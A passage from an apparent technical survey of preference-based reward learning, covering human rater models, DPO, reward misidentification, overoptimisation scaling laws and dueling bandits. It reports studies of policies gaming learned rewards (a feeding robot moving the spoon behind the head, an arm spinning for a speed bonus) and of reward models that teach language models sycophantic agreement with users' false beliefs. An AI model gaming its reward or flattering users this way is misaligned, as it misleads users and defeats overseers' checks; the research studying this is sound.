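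Partial return needed extra data to reach that result. In the first batch, the two clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before the run ended, so the comparisons could not determine the reward's zero point. Policies learned from this batch with partial return did worse than random driving, while those learned with regret were near-optimal. The researchers then collected a second batch to help partial return, including clips that reached the end of a run early.

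### What one grid can show

The experiment shows that people can take the start and end of a clip into account, so partial return does not always describe human preferences. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond the map. The raters had learned that the goal was to make money over a whole delivery, and had practised planning routes. Both may have encouraged them to look beyond the end of a three-move clip. Someone watching an unfamiliar robot has had no such practice, and may judge mostly by what is on the screen.

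The map also leaves several views untested. A clip of three moves has little room for a peak or a change of order, so the data provide almost no evidence about how people judge a clip as a whole. Nothing on the map is random, so the data can't show whether people favour good decisions or good luck. The results also cover only the third of recruits who passed both checks.

### Making people fit the model

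Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether a designer can get raters to follow the formula that the learning algorithm assumes. They tried three ways of doing this, mostly on the same delivery map, with separate groups for partial return, regret and no influence. The table gives the share of answers in which raters chose the clip with the better value under each formula.

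| Intervention | People per group | Partial return, without → with | Regret, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantities | 39–43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

In all four groups that the researchers did not try to influence, regret predicted more answers than partial return did. The participants were new, and one of the tasks was also new, with a spaceship and different rewards. This supports the 2022 result, although the two research teams overlap. In the training and rewording experiments, both clips started from the same square. That makes regret and bootstrapped return equivalent, so we cannot tell from those groups how much weight people give to the starting square.

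In the first experiment, each clip came with either its score or its "opportunity cost", the least money that the route had lost. Nobody told the raters to use these numbers, but many evidently did. Outside an experiment, a designer couldn't show raters these numbers, because calculating them requires the reward function that the designer is trying to learn.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught raters to calculate either partial return or regret. The raters practised on 18 pairs, most of them with feedback, and then judged 50 new pairs without help. In both groups, judgments moved towards the formula the raters had learned. When the raters switched to the spaceship task, those trained on partial return still followed it, but training on regret had no effect. The researchers suspect that fatigue explains the difference. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), the regret group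 rated staying focused at 2.4 and the partial-return group at 1.2. The regret group also felt less able to work out its quantity.

Rewording the question takes the least effort of the three. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people's answers towards partial return. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had almost no effect. People may already take the neutral question to be about decisions, but nine people per group is too few to rule out a modest effect.

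A further experiment added tunnels that send the van to a random exit, which made it possible to separate decisions from luck. With the neutral question, a formula that counts luck predicted 68% of answers and regret predicted 66%. With only ten people, that difference is too small to show which describes them better. A question meant to make raters count luck, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", instead made their answers fit regret significantly better, so designers can't assume that a new wording will have its intended effect.

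### Repairing the data or changing the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their methods change how people turn their goals into answers, but not the goals themselves. This is plausible for rewording the question, because "Which do you prefer?" is ambiguous, and a more precise question can remove the ambiguity without telling anyone what to value.

Training comes closer to replacing the preference. In the final comparisons, the trained raters were not asked which path they preferred. Those trained on partial return were asked which path had the highest score so far, and those trained on regret were asked which had the highest possible final score. These questions have correct answers, so a rater can answer them well while preferring the other path. When raters were asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7, the partial return group averaged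 4.2 and the regret group 6.3. Many raters in the partial return group had apparently learned to apply a rule they only partly agreed with.

In the experiment this did little harm, because everyone had learned the same rewards and the researchers could check the result. If the goal existed only in the rater's head, nobody could tell whether the answers reported it more clearly or replaced it with another. Raters may also adjust their answers for reasons of their own. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people overrode their judgement when they believed their answers would train an AI system.

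Answers that fit the formula better do not always produce a better reward. When people were trained to follow partial return, their answers fitted that formula much more closely, but the rewards learned from them were poor. The pairs were mostly random and included few clips that ended early, so the zero point was again hard to determine. Adding 50 simulated comparisons with clips that ended early improved the results considerably. A designer who trains raters to follow partial return therefore also has to choose pairs that suit it.

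Asking both questions may be better than picking one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that we can learn from judgements of outcomes that winning the lottery is better than losing, and from judgements of decisions that buying a ticket is a mistake. A learner can use both kinds of answer if each is recorded with the question that produced it.

### Errors that the logistic curve leaves out

Partial return and regret share a logistic curve in which the chance of an error depends only on the gap between the two clips' scores. This is doubtful on the delivery map, where a wrong turn next to the destination is obvious but an equally bad one on the far side of the map may escape most people. The curve gives both the same error rate. When two options are nearly identical, people can also be more decisive than the scores predict, as the votes on related chatbots showed. No single value of the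 rationality parameter fits both cases.

Like Christiano and colleagues, Knox and colleagues also added a constant chance of a random answer to their models, but they fitted its size to the delivery data. This did not improve any of the models. The result is weaker evidence against careless errors than it seems, because they had already excluded everyone who had preferred hitting a sheep, which is exactly the kind of mistake the extra term should account for.

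Other departures have mostly been the subject of simulation. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark of two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks with six simulated raters. Five of them differ from a perfect rater in one respect each:

| Simulated rater | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the larger sum of rewards |
| Stochastic | Follows the logistic formula with $\beta = 1$ |
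| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both sums fall below a threshold |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their sums are close |
| Myopic | Gives recent steps more weight |

The myopic rater replaces the plain sum over a clip of $H$ steps with

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t, a_t), \qquad \gamma = 0.9$$

In a clip of 25 steps, the first step then counts only 8% as much as the last. The "mistake" rater is more careless than the one Christiano and colleagues assumed. Their rater answers at random 10% of the time, and so is wrong on only 5% of obvious pairs.

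Skipped pairs and ties did little damage compared with wrong answers. On the hardest walking task, the raters who skipped pairs or declared ties even led to better policies than the perfect rater, possibly because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips pushes their predicted rewards further apart than they should be.

Lee and colleagues accept that none of these simulated raters may match a real person exactly, and suggest combining them. The raters' settings are round numbers chosen for stress tests, not estimates from human answers. The raters also never tire, so they are as reliable on the last pair as on the first. People seem to skip pairs for different reasons. In the training experiment, raters without training answered "can't tell" 27 times in 500, and those trained to compare scores did so only 3 times. Both groups saw the same clips, so the difference came from how clear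 the question was, not from how bad the clips were.

Policies trained on human answers often perform about as well as policies trained on simulated ones. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares them on seven sets of recorded robot behaviour and reports average scores of 78.6 for simulated answers and 75.5 for human ones. The scores differed by less than 2 points on the four robot-arm tasks, but on one set of recordings of a two-legged robot, simulated answers scored 108.1 and human ones 90.8. Even where the scores are similar, people and programs may have given different answers, because quite different answers can lead to the same policy.

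Whether the answers come from people or a simulation can also affect how well a method scores. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), the Preference Transformer did much worse with simulated answers than with human ones when paired with one training algorithm, but about equally well with another. The paper's own method did best on average with both kinds of answer, but the paper concludes that the two kinds are not interchangeable. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, a four-legged robot learned better from human answers than from simulated ones. They attribute this to an instruction to prefer robots that stood upright.

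### How strong a preference is

A choice shows which trajectory a person prefers, but not how strongly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann and colleagues) ranks preferences by strength, using signs of strength such as response time in the loss.

Suppose one rater answers two comparisons, the first in 1.2 seconds and the second in 2.3. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the predicted differences in score between the preferred and the rejected item. The method treats the two comparisons as entries in a ranking, with the faster one on top, and adds a third entry with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom. The probability of this ranking is

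$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}$$

With $s_1 = 1.7$ and $s_2 = 0.5$, the probability of the ranking is 42%. If the model swaps the two values, the probability falls to 17%, although it still predicts both choices correctly. Training therefore increases the difference for the faster answer. The entry at 0 keeps both differences positive, so the model also learns which item won each comparison. With only one comparison in the ranking, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

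Response times worked well in simulation but not with real people. Kaufmann and colleagues found that ranking by response time did not help on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 workers compared answers from language models, with four judgements for each pair. The workers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded times probably included much more than the time spent choosing. Asking people directly whether a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance.

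Agreement between the four workers was the most useful signal. Using it raised accuracy on the same benchmark by 3.0 points, and matched the standard method with about 30% fewer pairs. This shows that agreement helps a reward model generalise, but not that it measures how much a person cares. For example, everyone may prefer the version without a spelling mistake even though nobody cares much about the difference.

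There is even less evidence for trajectories. Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method without human participants on three simulated robots and a driving task, using the true difference in return as the measure of strength. The reward models became more accurate and the policies generally improved, but many of the differences could be due to chance because each setting had only five runs.

### What would settle the dispute

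The human evidence for regret comes from small maps with taught rewards, and several groups had only nine or ten people. A better test would use a richer task, such as videos of a robot clearing a table, and let raters use their own idea of a good job. Without a taught reward, nobody can calculate the sums or the regret directly, so each model would have to learn a reward function from some people's answers and then predict the answers of others.

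Testing on people whose answers weren't used in training matters more here than in the delivery task, where the main formulas had only a scale to fit. A large network with memory could learn the habits of particular raters and look better than it is. The comparison would also need networks of similar size and equally careful tuning, since the tests of the Preference Transformer show how much a weak baseline can distort the result.

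Researchers can test some predictions without knowing anyone's reward function. Under the standard view, raters should split evenly between two clips that contain the same steps in a different order, as long as the state includes everything that affects the reward. The regret view predicts an even split between a clip where a gamble wins and one where the same gamble loses, so if raters reliably prefer the win, they are not judging decisions alone.

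Asking each person some of the questions twice would show how accurate any model could be. If people repeat their own answer 82% of the time and their errors are independent, the best achievable accuracy is 90%. A model with 88% accuracy would then be close to that limit, but it would be 12 points short if people never contradicted themselves. Response times would provide another check without requiring extra questions, because people should hesitate more over pairs that a good model scores as close.

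Predicting people's answers is only half of the test, as the raters trained on partial return showed. People who supplied none of the training comparisons should also choose between policies trained with the different models.

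## Whether the learned reward holds up when a policy is trained on it

A reward model can predict people's answers well and still produce a bad policy. Training can fail in three ways. In statistical overfitting, the reward model fits chance patterns in its training answers and predicts new comparisons badly. In reward misidentification, it predicts new comparisons well, but the policy trained on it performs badly. In overoptimisation, the policy improves at first and then gets worse, while its score from the reward model keeps rising. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons can detect overfitting, but it can miss the other two failures.

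### Scores that grow without limit

Suppose a rater compares clips A and B once and prefers A. If the model scores A higher by $s$, the logistic loss for this answer is $\log(1+e^{-s})$. The loss shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so further training always widens the gap. The same happens with any number of comparisons if some set of scores ranks every pair as the raters did, because doubling those scores doubles every gap and lowers every term of the loss.

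Real data often allow this, because most pairs appear only once and a large network can fit almost any set of answers. Suppose 70% of people would prefer A. If ten people answered and split 7 to 3, the best-fitting reward gap would be log(7/3) = 0.85. With only one answer, the data contain no disagreement, so the fit moves towards certainty that the chosen trajectory is better, and 30% of the time that trajectory is B.

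Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random limits the damage from absurd answers but doesn't stop this growth. The loss still falls as the gap widens, but towards 0.05 instead of 0. Regularisation does stop the growth. In the example, adding a penalty of $0.05s^2$ puts the minimum at a gap of 1.6, which corresponds to an 84% chance of preferring A. Penalising large weights in the network has a similar effect. Early stopping ends training when the loss on held-out comparisons stops falling, before the scores grow too far. With either method, the apparent strength of a preference depends partly on the designer's settings.

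Another response is to choose a loss that a finite gap can minimise:

| Gap in favour of the preferred clip | Logistic loss | Quadratic loss $(s-1)^2$ | Hinge loss $\max(0, 1-s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 9 | 0 |

The quadratic loss pulls a score gap larger than 1 back to 1, while the hinge loss doesn't penalize it. With many answers about one pair, the quadratic loss is minimized at a gap of 0.4 if 70% of raters prefer A, and at 1 if all do. Unanimous answers therefore no longer push the scores towards infinity.

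### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, although it fits no separate reward model. It starts from the usual objective, which is to earn a high reward while paying a penalty of strength $\tau$ for diverging from a reference model. For a reward $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a constant that cancels in comparisons. The method puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. If a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$ with

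$$s = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

Training adjusts the policy directly, and the gap $s$ can again grow without limit, making the rejected answer ever less probable relative to the preferred one. Suppose the reference model gives both answers the same probability and $\tau$ is 1. With the quadratic loss, the odds in favor of the preferred answer stop rising at 2.7 to 1, but with the logistic loss, a single judgment from one rater can keep raising them for as long as training lasts. A larger $\tau$ slows this growth but does not stop it.

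Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, compared the three losses on summarising Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. With each loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the penalty got weaker and the policy moved further from the reference model. With weak penalties, the models were best after a quarter of one pass through the data. They had not yet seen any comparison twice, so memorising repeated labels cannot fully explain the decline. The quadratic loss was less prone to the decline, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none.

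The smallest model's performance declined almost immediately. Its implied rewards also tracked answer length more closely than the larger models' did, perhaps because a model with limited capacity relies on simple features. A length penalty changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found failures even when the reward model had plenty of error-free data. In their three simulated tasks, an arm reaches for a target, a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. They took an expert policy for each task, replaced anything from none to all of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 runs. A program compared every pair of runs by their true reward, giving 52,326 comparisons.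 They trained the reward model with weight penalties and early stopping, and tested it on 1,770 comparisons of new runs.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The reinforcement learning algorithm produced these results by finding behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly. In every task, the learned reward gave the policy trained on it a higher total than it gave the policy trained on the true reward. For feeding, the totals were 277 and 124. The algorithm was therefore not at fault. Overfitting doesn't explain the results either, because the reward models were about as accurate on new comparisons as on the training data.

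In the feeding task, most of the recorded runs bring the spoon towards the mouth from the front. Let $x$ be the spoon's position in centimetres, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward includes a penalty for the distance $|x|$, but the learned reward increased with $x$. Until the spoon passes the mouth, $-|x|$ and $x$ are equal, so comparing runs that stay in front of the mouth cannot distinguish them. If the spoon moves 20 centimetres past the mouth, $-|x|$ is −20 but $x$ is +20. The learned reward therefore favoured moving the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head.

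In the reaching task, the trained policy folded up the arm and spun it. Fast movement was correlated with slightly higher reward in the recorded runs, so the reward model gave a small bonus for speed. The policy spun the arm faster than in any of those runs, and the bonus added up to more than the reward for reaching the target. Yet the same reward model had correctly ranked a recorded run with a folded arm below one that reached the target.

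Joint angles and speeds do not affect the true reward in the reaching task. When Tien and colleagues removed these distractor features from the reward model's input, the policy improved greatly, and it did worse the more distractors they left in. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model requires as input.

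Hiding information that the preferences depend on hurt performance even more. In one version of the feeding task, policies trained on the learned reward succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model had all the relevant inputs. Without information about the food, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time with the same information hidden, so the failure came from the reward model, which could not learn the goal without that information.

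A reward model can fail even when it receives all the inputs it needs. In a task where a robot scratches an itch, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the itch, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The reward model received all these measurements but failed to learn how they combine. Adding a single input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched improved performance sharply. Larger networks didn't reliably help. In one test, a larger network matched the true reward more closely than a smaller one on the recorded runs, but less closely in the situations that the policy reached during training.

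Tien and colleagues also tested a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the reward model's inputs. With the two larger datasets, the learned reward ranked policies in roughly the same order as the true reward. The method may therefore be safer when the goal depends on a single input. All these experiments used small networks and simulated raters, so they show that misidentification can happen under favourable conditions, but not how often it happens with human raters.

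Reward models for language are much less accurate than these. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra report that their accuracy on held-out comparisons peaks at 60% to 75% in practice. Disagreement between raters may explain part of the shortfall. Lambert and Calandra argue that developers should not assume that a better reward model score means a better language model. In support of this, Rafailov and colleagues found no visible relation, among models of the same size, between how accurately the implied reward predicted preferences and how good the summaries were.

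### Why noise hurts here and helps in theory

Tien and colleagues then let the simulated rater make mistakes. When the rater followed the logistic formula, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong in the datasets they checked. The reward models remained highly accurate on test comparisons, but the policies trained on them became much worse. Adding comparisons with the same share of errors seemed to make the policies even worse. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced worse policies than others that were trained on less data and had an accuracy of 98.5%.

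This does not contradict the theorem that a rater's errors reveal the size of differences in reward, because the theorem assumes unlimited answers about every possible segment, enough to measure how often the rater errs on each pair. In the experiments, each pair had only one answer, so the learner could not measure error rates. It could only treat a wrong label as evidence about the runs and adjust the reward to fit. The data also did not cover many of the situations that a policy can reach, so an adjustment that hardly changed the scores of recorded runs could change the reward a lot elsewhere.

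### Training a new policy on a finished reward model

In the 2017 algorithm, the policy and the reward model are trained together, so a good final policy doesn't prove that the final reward model is good. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested the reward model separately by freezing it and training a new policy on it from scratch. On a simulated running robot, they varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons while keeping the number of comparisons the same. When the original policy trained longer between rounds, it performed better, but the new policies performed worse.

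The choice of clips is probably the cause. Nearly all the compared clips showed good running when the original policy trained for 8 million steps in total, whereas they ranged from bad to good when it trained for 1 million. A new policy begins by flailing, and a reward model trained on few comparisons of flailing cannot guide it well. The reward model in the 2017 Pong experiment had the opposite gap, because its comparisons showed only a beginner's play.

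Someone who needs only one working robot can keep the original policy and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues object that this method learns policies, so calling it reward learning is inaccurate. A reward model that works only alongside its original policy is no use for training a different design of agent, or for training with a better algorithm later. McKinney and colleagues' evidence comes from simple tasks. In small grid worlds, training the original policy for longer did not noticeably increase the failures.

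### The rise and fall of true quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes as a policy is optimised further against a learned reward. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

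They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. They measured the distance from the original policy as $d = \sqrt{KL}$, where $KL$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original. For best-of-$n$, $KL = \log n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 148 answers gives a distance of 2. The improvement in the gold score followed

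$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the location of the peak:

| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $a/(2b)$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Improvement at the peak | $a^2/(4b)$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
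| Distance at which the improvement is lost | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the improvement from best-of-$n$ peaks at 1 at a distance of 2 and falls to zero at a distance of 4, which would take about 24 million answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the original policy for the same gain, so distances are not comparable between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

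With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data were no better than one, but four times as many comparisons gave much better results. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance.

Random errors alone would not necessarily make quality fall. Suppose the learned score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above the mean are then, on average, only 1 point above it in true quality, and those that score 4 points above it are 2 points better than the mean. Choosing higher-scoring answers therefore still improves quality, but by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues infer that the decline must have another cause. Some errors may be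 far larger than normal noise would produce, or they may be systematic, like the reward for moving the spoon behind the head.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, and the gold model had the same architecture as the models that learned from it, so people may be harder to imitate. Lambert describes the same pattern as a recurring feature of language-model training, where the reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the win rates that Rafailov and colleagues measured for direct preference optimisation, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well. Their data therefore support a rise and fall more strongly than they support this exact formula.

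### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume that the qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that each possible answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ from the original policy, the average gain in quality is at most

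$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about answers that were not compared. The best of $n$ normal draws is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average when $n$ is large, so even perfect knowledge of the compared answers would limit the gain to about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$. If $\sigma$ and $p$ are both 1, this limit is about 3.9 for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million.

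The formula also suggests that the policy's divergence budget should grow in step with $\log(pM)$, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of divergence. A smaller budget leaves information unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. The bound explains why the gains stop, but not why quality falls. In the proof, the learned reward is the expected quality given the comparisons, so extra divergence neither helps nor harms. In practice, extra divergence can lower quality because a real reward model has errors that a policy can exploit.

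Aouad and colleagues measured how the highest true quality that best-of-$n$ reaches depends on $M$, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the human and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak quality, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the larger models.

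The pattern largely held when the labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of them. The tests used no human raters, and the researchers chose or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. The results still suggest that the gains from collecting more comparisons of the same kind shrink rapidly.

### Rewards for agreeing with the user

More comparisons do not remove a bias that raters share, such as the preference for flattery, or sycophancy, that Shapira and colleagues study. With the same penalised objective as before, they show that training changes how often the policy agrees with a user's false belief by

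$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(g,\ e^{r/\tau}\right)}{\operatorname{E}\!\left[e^{r/\tau}\right]}$$

where $g$ is 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Both the covariance and the average are over the original policy's answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive.

Suppose the original policy agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, and that agreeing answers score 1 and corrections score 0. Training raises agreement to 54% with $\tau = 1$ and to 76% with $\tau = 0.5$. If the original policy never agrees, the covariance is zero and training does not introduce agreement.

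Whether agreement rises or falls can also depend on how hard the policy optimises the reward. Suppose corrections always score 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and 10% score 3. Corrections then have the higher average score, and with a strong penalty of $\tau = 10$, agreement falls very slightly below 30%. With a weaker penalty of $\tau = 1$, the few high-scoring answers dominate and agreement rises to 43%.

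The bias in the reward comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the fitted reward is higher on average for agreeing answers exactly when the average log-odds of preferring agreement in these pairs is positive. This average can be negative even when the majority prefers agreement in most pairs. For example, if raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but prefer the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the reward is slightly higher on average for corrections.

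To see how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user expressed a mistaken belief. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ sampling agreed with the user more often on these questions and less often on the rest, so the measured bias predicted which way optimisation would move the policy.

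Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, suggest that a policy exploits features such as flattery and excessive length, politeness and formatting because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. To discourage flattery, a developer can subtract a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents agreement from increasing, which is 1 in the first example above, but they did not test it in training. The penalty also requires a reliable detector of agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

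### Adding fresh or better-chosen comparisons

Collecting fresh comparisons during training was essential in the 2017 experiments, but it did not solve the problem for Tien and colleagues. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the older runs, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. The policies remained poor even though test error remained low. This may be because the new runs made up only a small part of the data, so the reward model could predict most comparisons without correcting its error. McKinney and colleagues also found retraining failures with a method that collected comparisons throughout training.

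Choosing comparisons more carefully may help. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid tasks with misleading clues. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that becomes still when the agent stops. In runs where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water and success occur together, so a reward model may learn to reward still water anywhere.

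One method selects the trajectory whose place in the ranking should be most informative about the reward model, then asks for comparisons to find that place. Each new trajectory's position implies how it compares with every trajectory already ranked, so a few answers produce many training pairs. On a task with lava, this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7. The method had the best average on five of the six tasks, but each result comes from only five runs and the statistical evidence is weak. The researchers expect the method to be sensitive to wrong answers, since one mistake can misplace a trajectory relative to many others.

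### Averaging several reward models

Separately trained reward models are likely to make different errors in situations that the data do not cover. Suppose five of them score an unfamiliar behaviour 8, 1, 0, 2 and −1, and a familiar one 3, 3, 2, 3 and 4. An agent that uses only the first model will prefer the unfamiliar behaviour. An agent that uses the average of all five will prefer the familiar one, because the averages are 2 and 3. A pessimistic learner lowers the reward below the average where the models disagree, or uses the lowest of the five scores.

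McKinney and colleagues tested averaging the outputs of several reward models in a grid with two rooms, where the agent earns a reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, so the comparisons contained little information about it. When trained on a single reward model, some new policies scored far higher than the original, but almost as many scored far lower, some close to zero. When trained on the average of five, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies did equally well with either kind of reward, so evaluating only them would have missed the benefit of averaging.

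Research that Aouad and colleagues cite found that ensembles also reduce overoptimisation in language models, but one of those studies concludes that they do not eliminate reward hacking. An ensemble helps only where its members disagree. If almost every recorded spoon approaches from the front, all five reward models may learn to reward the signed position. They will then all give a high score to a spoon behind the head, and neither averaging nor pessimism will correct the error.

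### Penalising movement away from the data

Another remedy is to penalise a policy for behaving differently from the data. Tien and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish situations in the recorded runs from those the policy reached, and subtracted a penalty based on its output from the reward, but results got worse. The second network stayed fixed while the policy trained, so the policy could exploit its errors as well as those of the reward model.

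The usual penalty in language-model training compares the policy's probabilities with those of the original model, so it adds no separate network for the policy to exploit. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not change the gold score at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Rafailov and colleagues also found that the strength of the penalty mainly determined how far the policy moved. A developer still has to find the right strength by measuring quality without relying on the reward model.

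Staying close to an existing policy is more useful when that policy is good. A language model already writes sensible answers before it is trained on the learned reward, but a robot may begin with no useful behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tested penalties for visiting different states from those a mediocre reference policy visits. These penalties corrected the behaviour less well than comparisons with the same reference policy.

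### Correcting a hand-written reward

That paper's own method corrects a hand-written reward, so it can build on what the designer already knows. For example, if the designer has specified that distance to the mouth matters, the method does not have to learn the difference between a distance and a signed position from comparisons. The method also collects fresh comparisons between runs of the current policy and the reference policy, so any exploit the current policy has found appears in the data.

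The researchers tested this method of correcting flawed rewards with comparisons on four simulated tasks. In one, a reward for average speed leads self-driving cars to block a motorway entrance so that other vehicles cannot join. In another, the reward for a controller that gives insulin to a patient with diabetes puts too much weight on cost. The other two involve pandemic restrictions and watering tomatoes. By the end, the corrected rewards matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, and the resulting policies outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. A program supplied the comparisons, and each result averages three runs.

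New policies trained on the corrected rewards also performed reliably, so the rewards passed the test that McKinney and colleagues recommend. Longer training on the finished reward gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually made the policy worse in the insulin task. There, a developer would have to monitor the patient's simulated health as well as the reward to know when to stop training.

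## The same comparisons in bandit problems

Bandit problems don't involve states or time, which cause much of the difficulty in learning from trajectories. In the ordinary version, a learner repeatedly picks one of $K$ options and sees its payoff, like a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options in each round and sees only which one wins.

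In bandit problems, options are still compared in pairs, and a link function, usually the logistic function, still converts the difference between their scores into a probability of winning. An option has no steps, so the model no longer needs to treat a score as a sum over steps, and nobody has to work out which step led to the preference.

Three of the four views of what a comparison reports also become equivalent. An option's partial return is a single reward, its advantage is that reward minus the best available one, and its worth as a whole is one number. The difference between two options is the same under all three views, so the only open question is whether a single score explains the answers.

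### Search engines that learn from clicks

The problem came from web search. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, wanted to improve a search engine using data from its users. Clicks are a poor measure of quality on their own, because people tend to click results near the top of the page whether or not they are relevant. Clicks are more reliable for comparing two rankings that appear on the same page.

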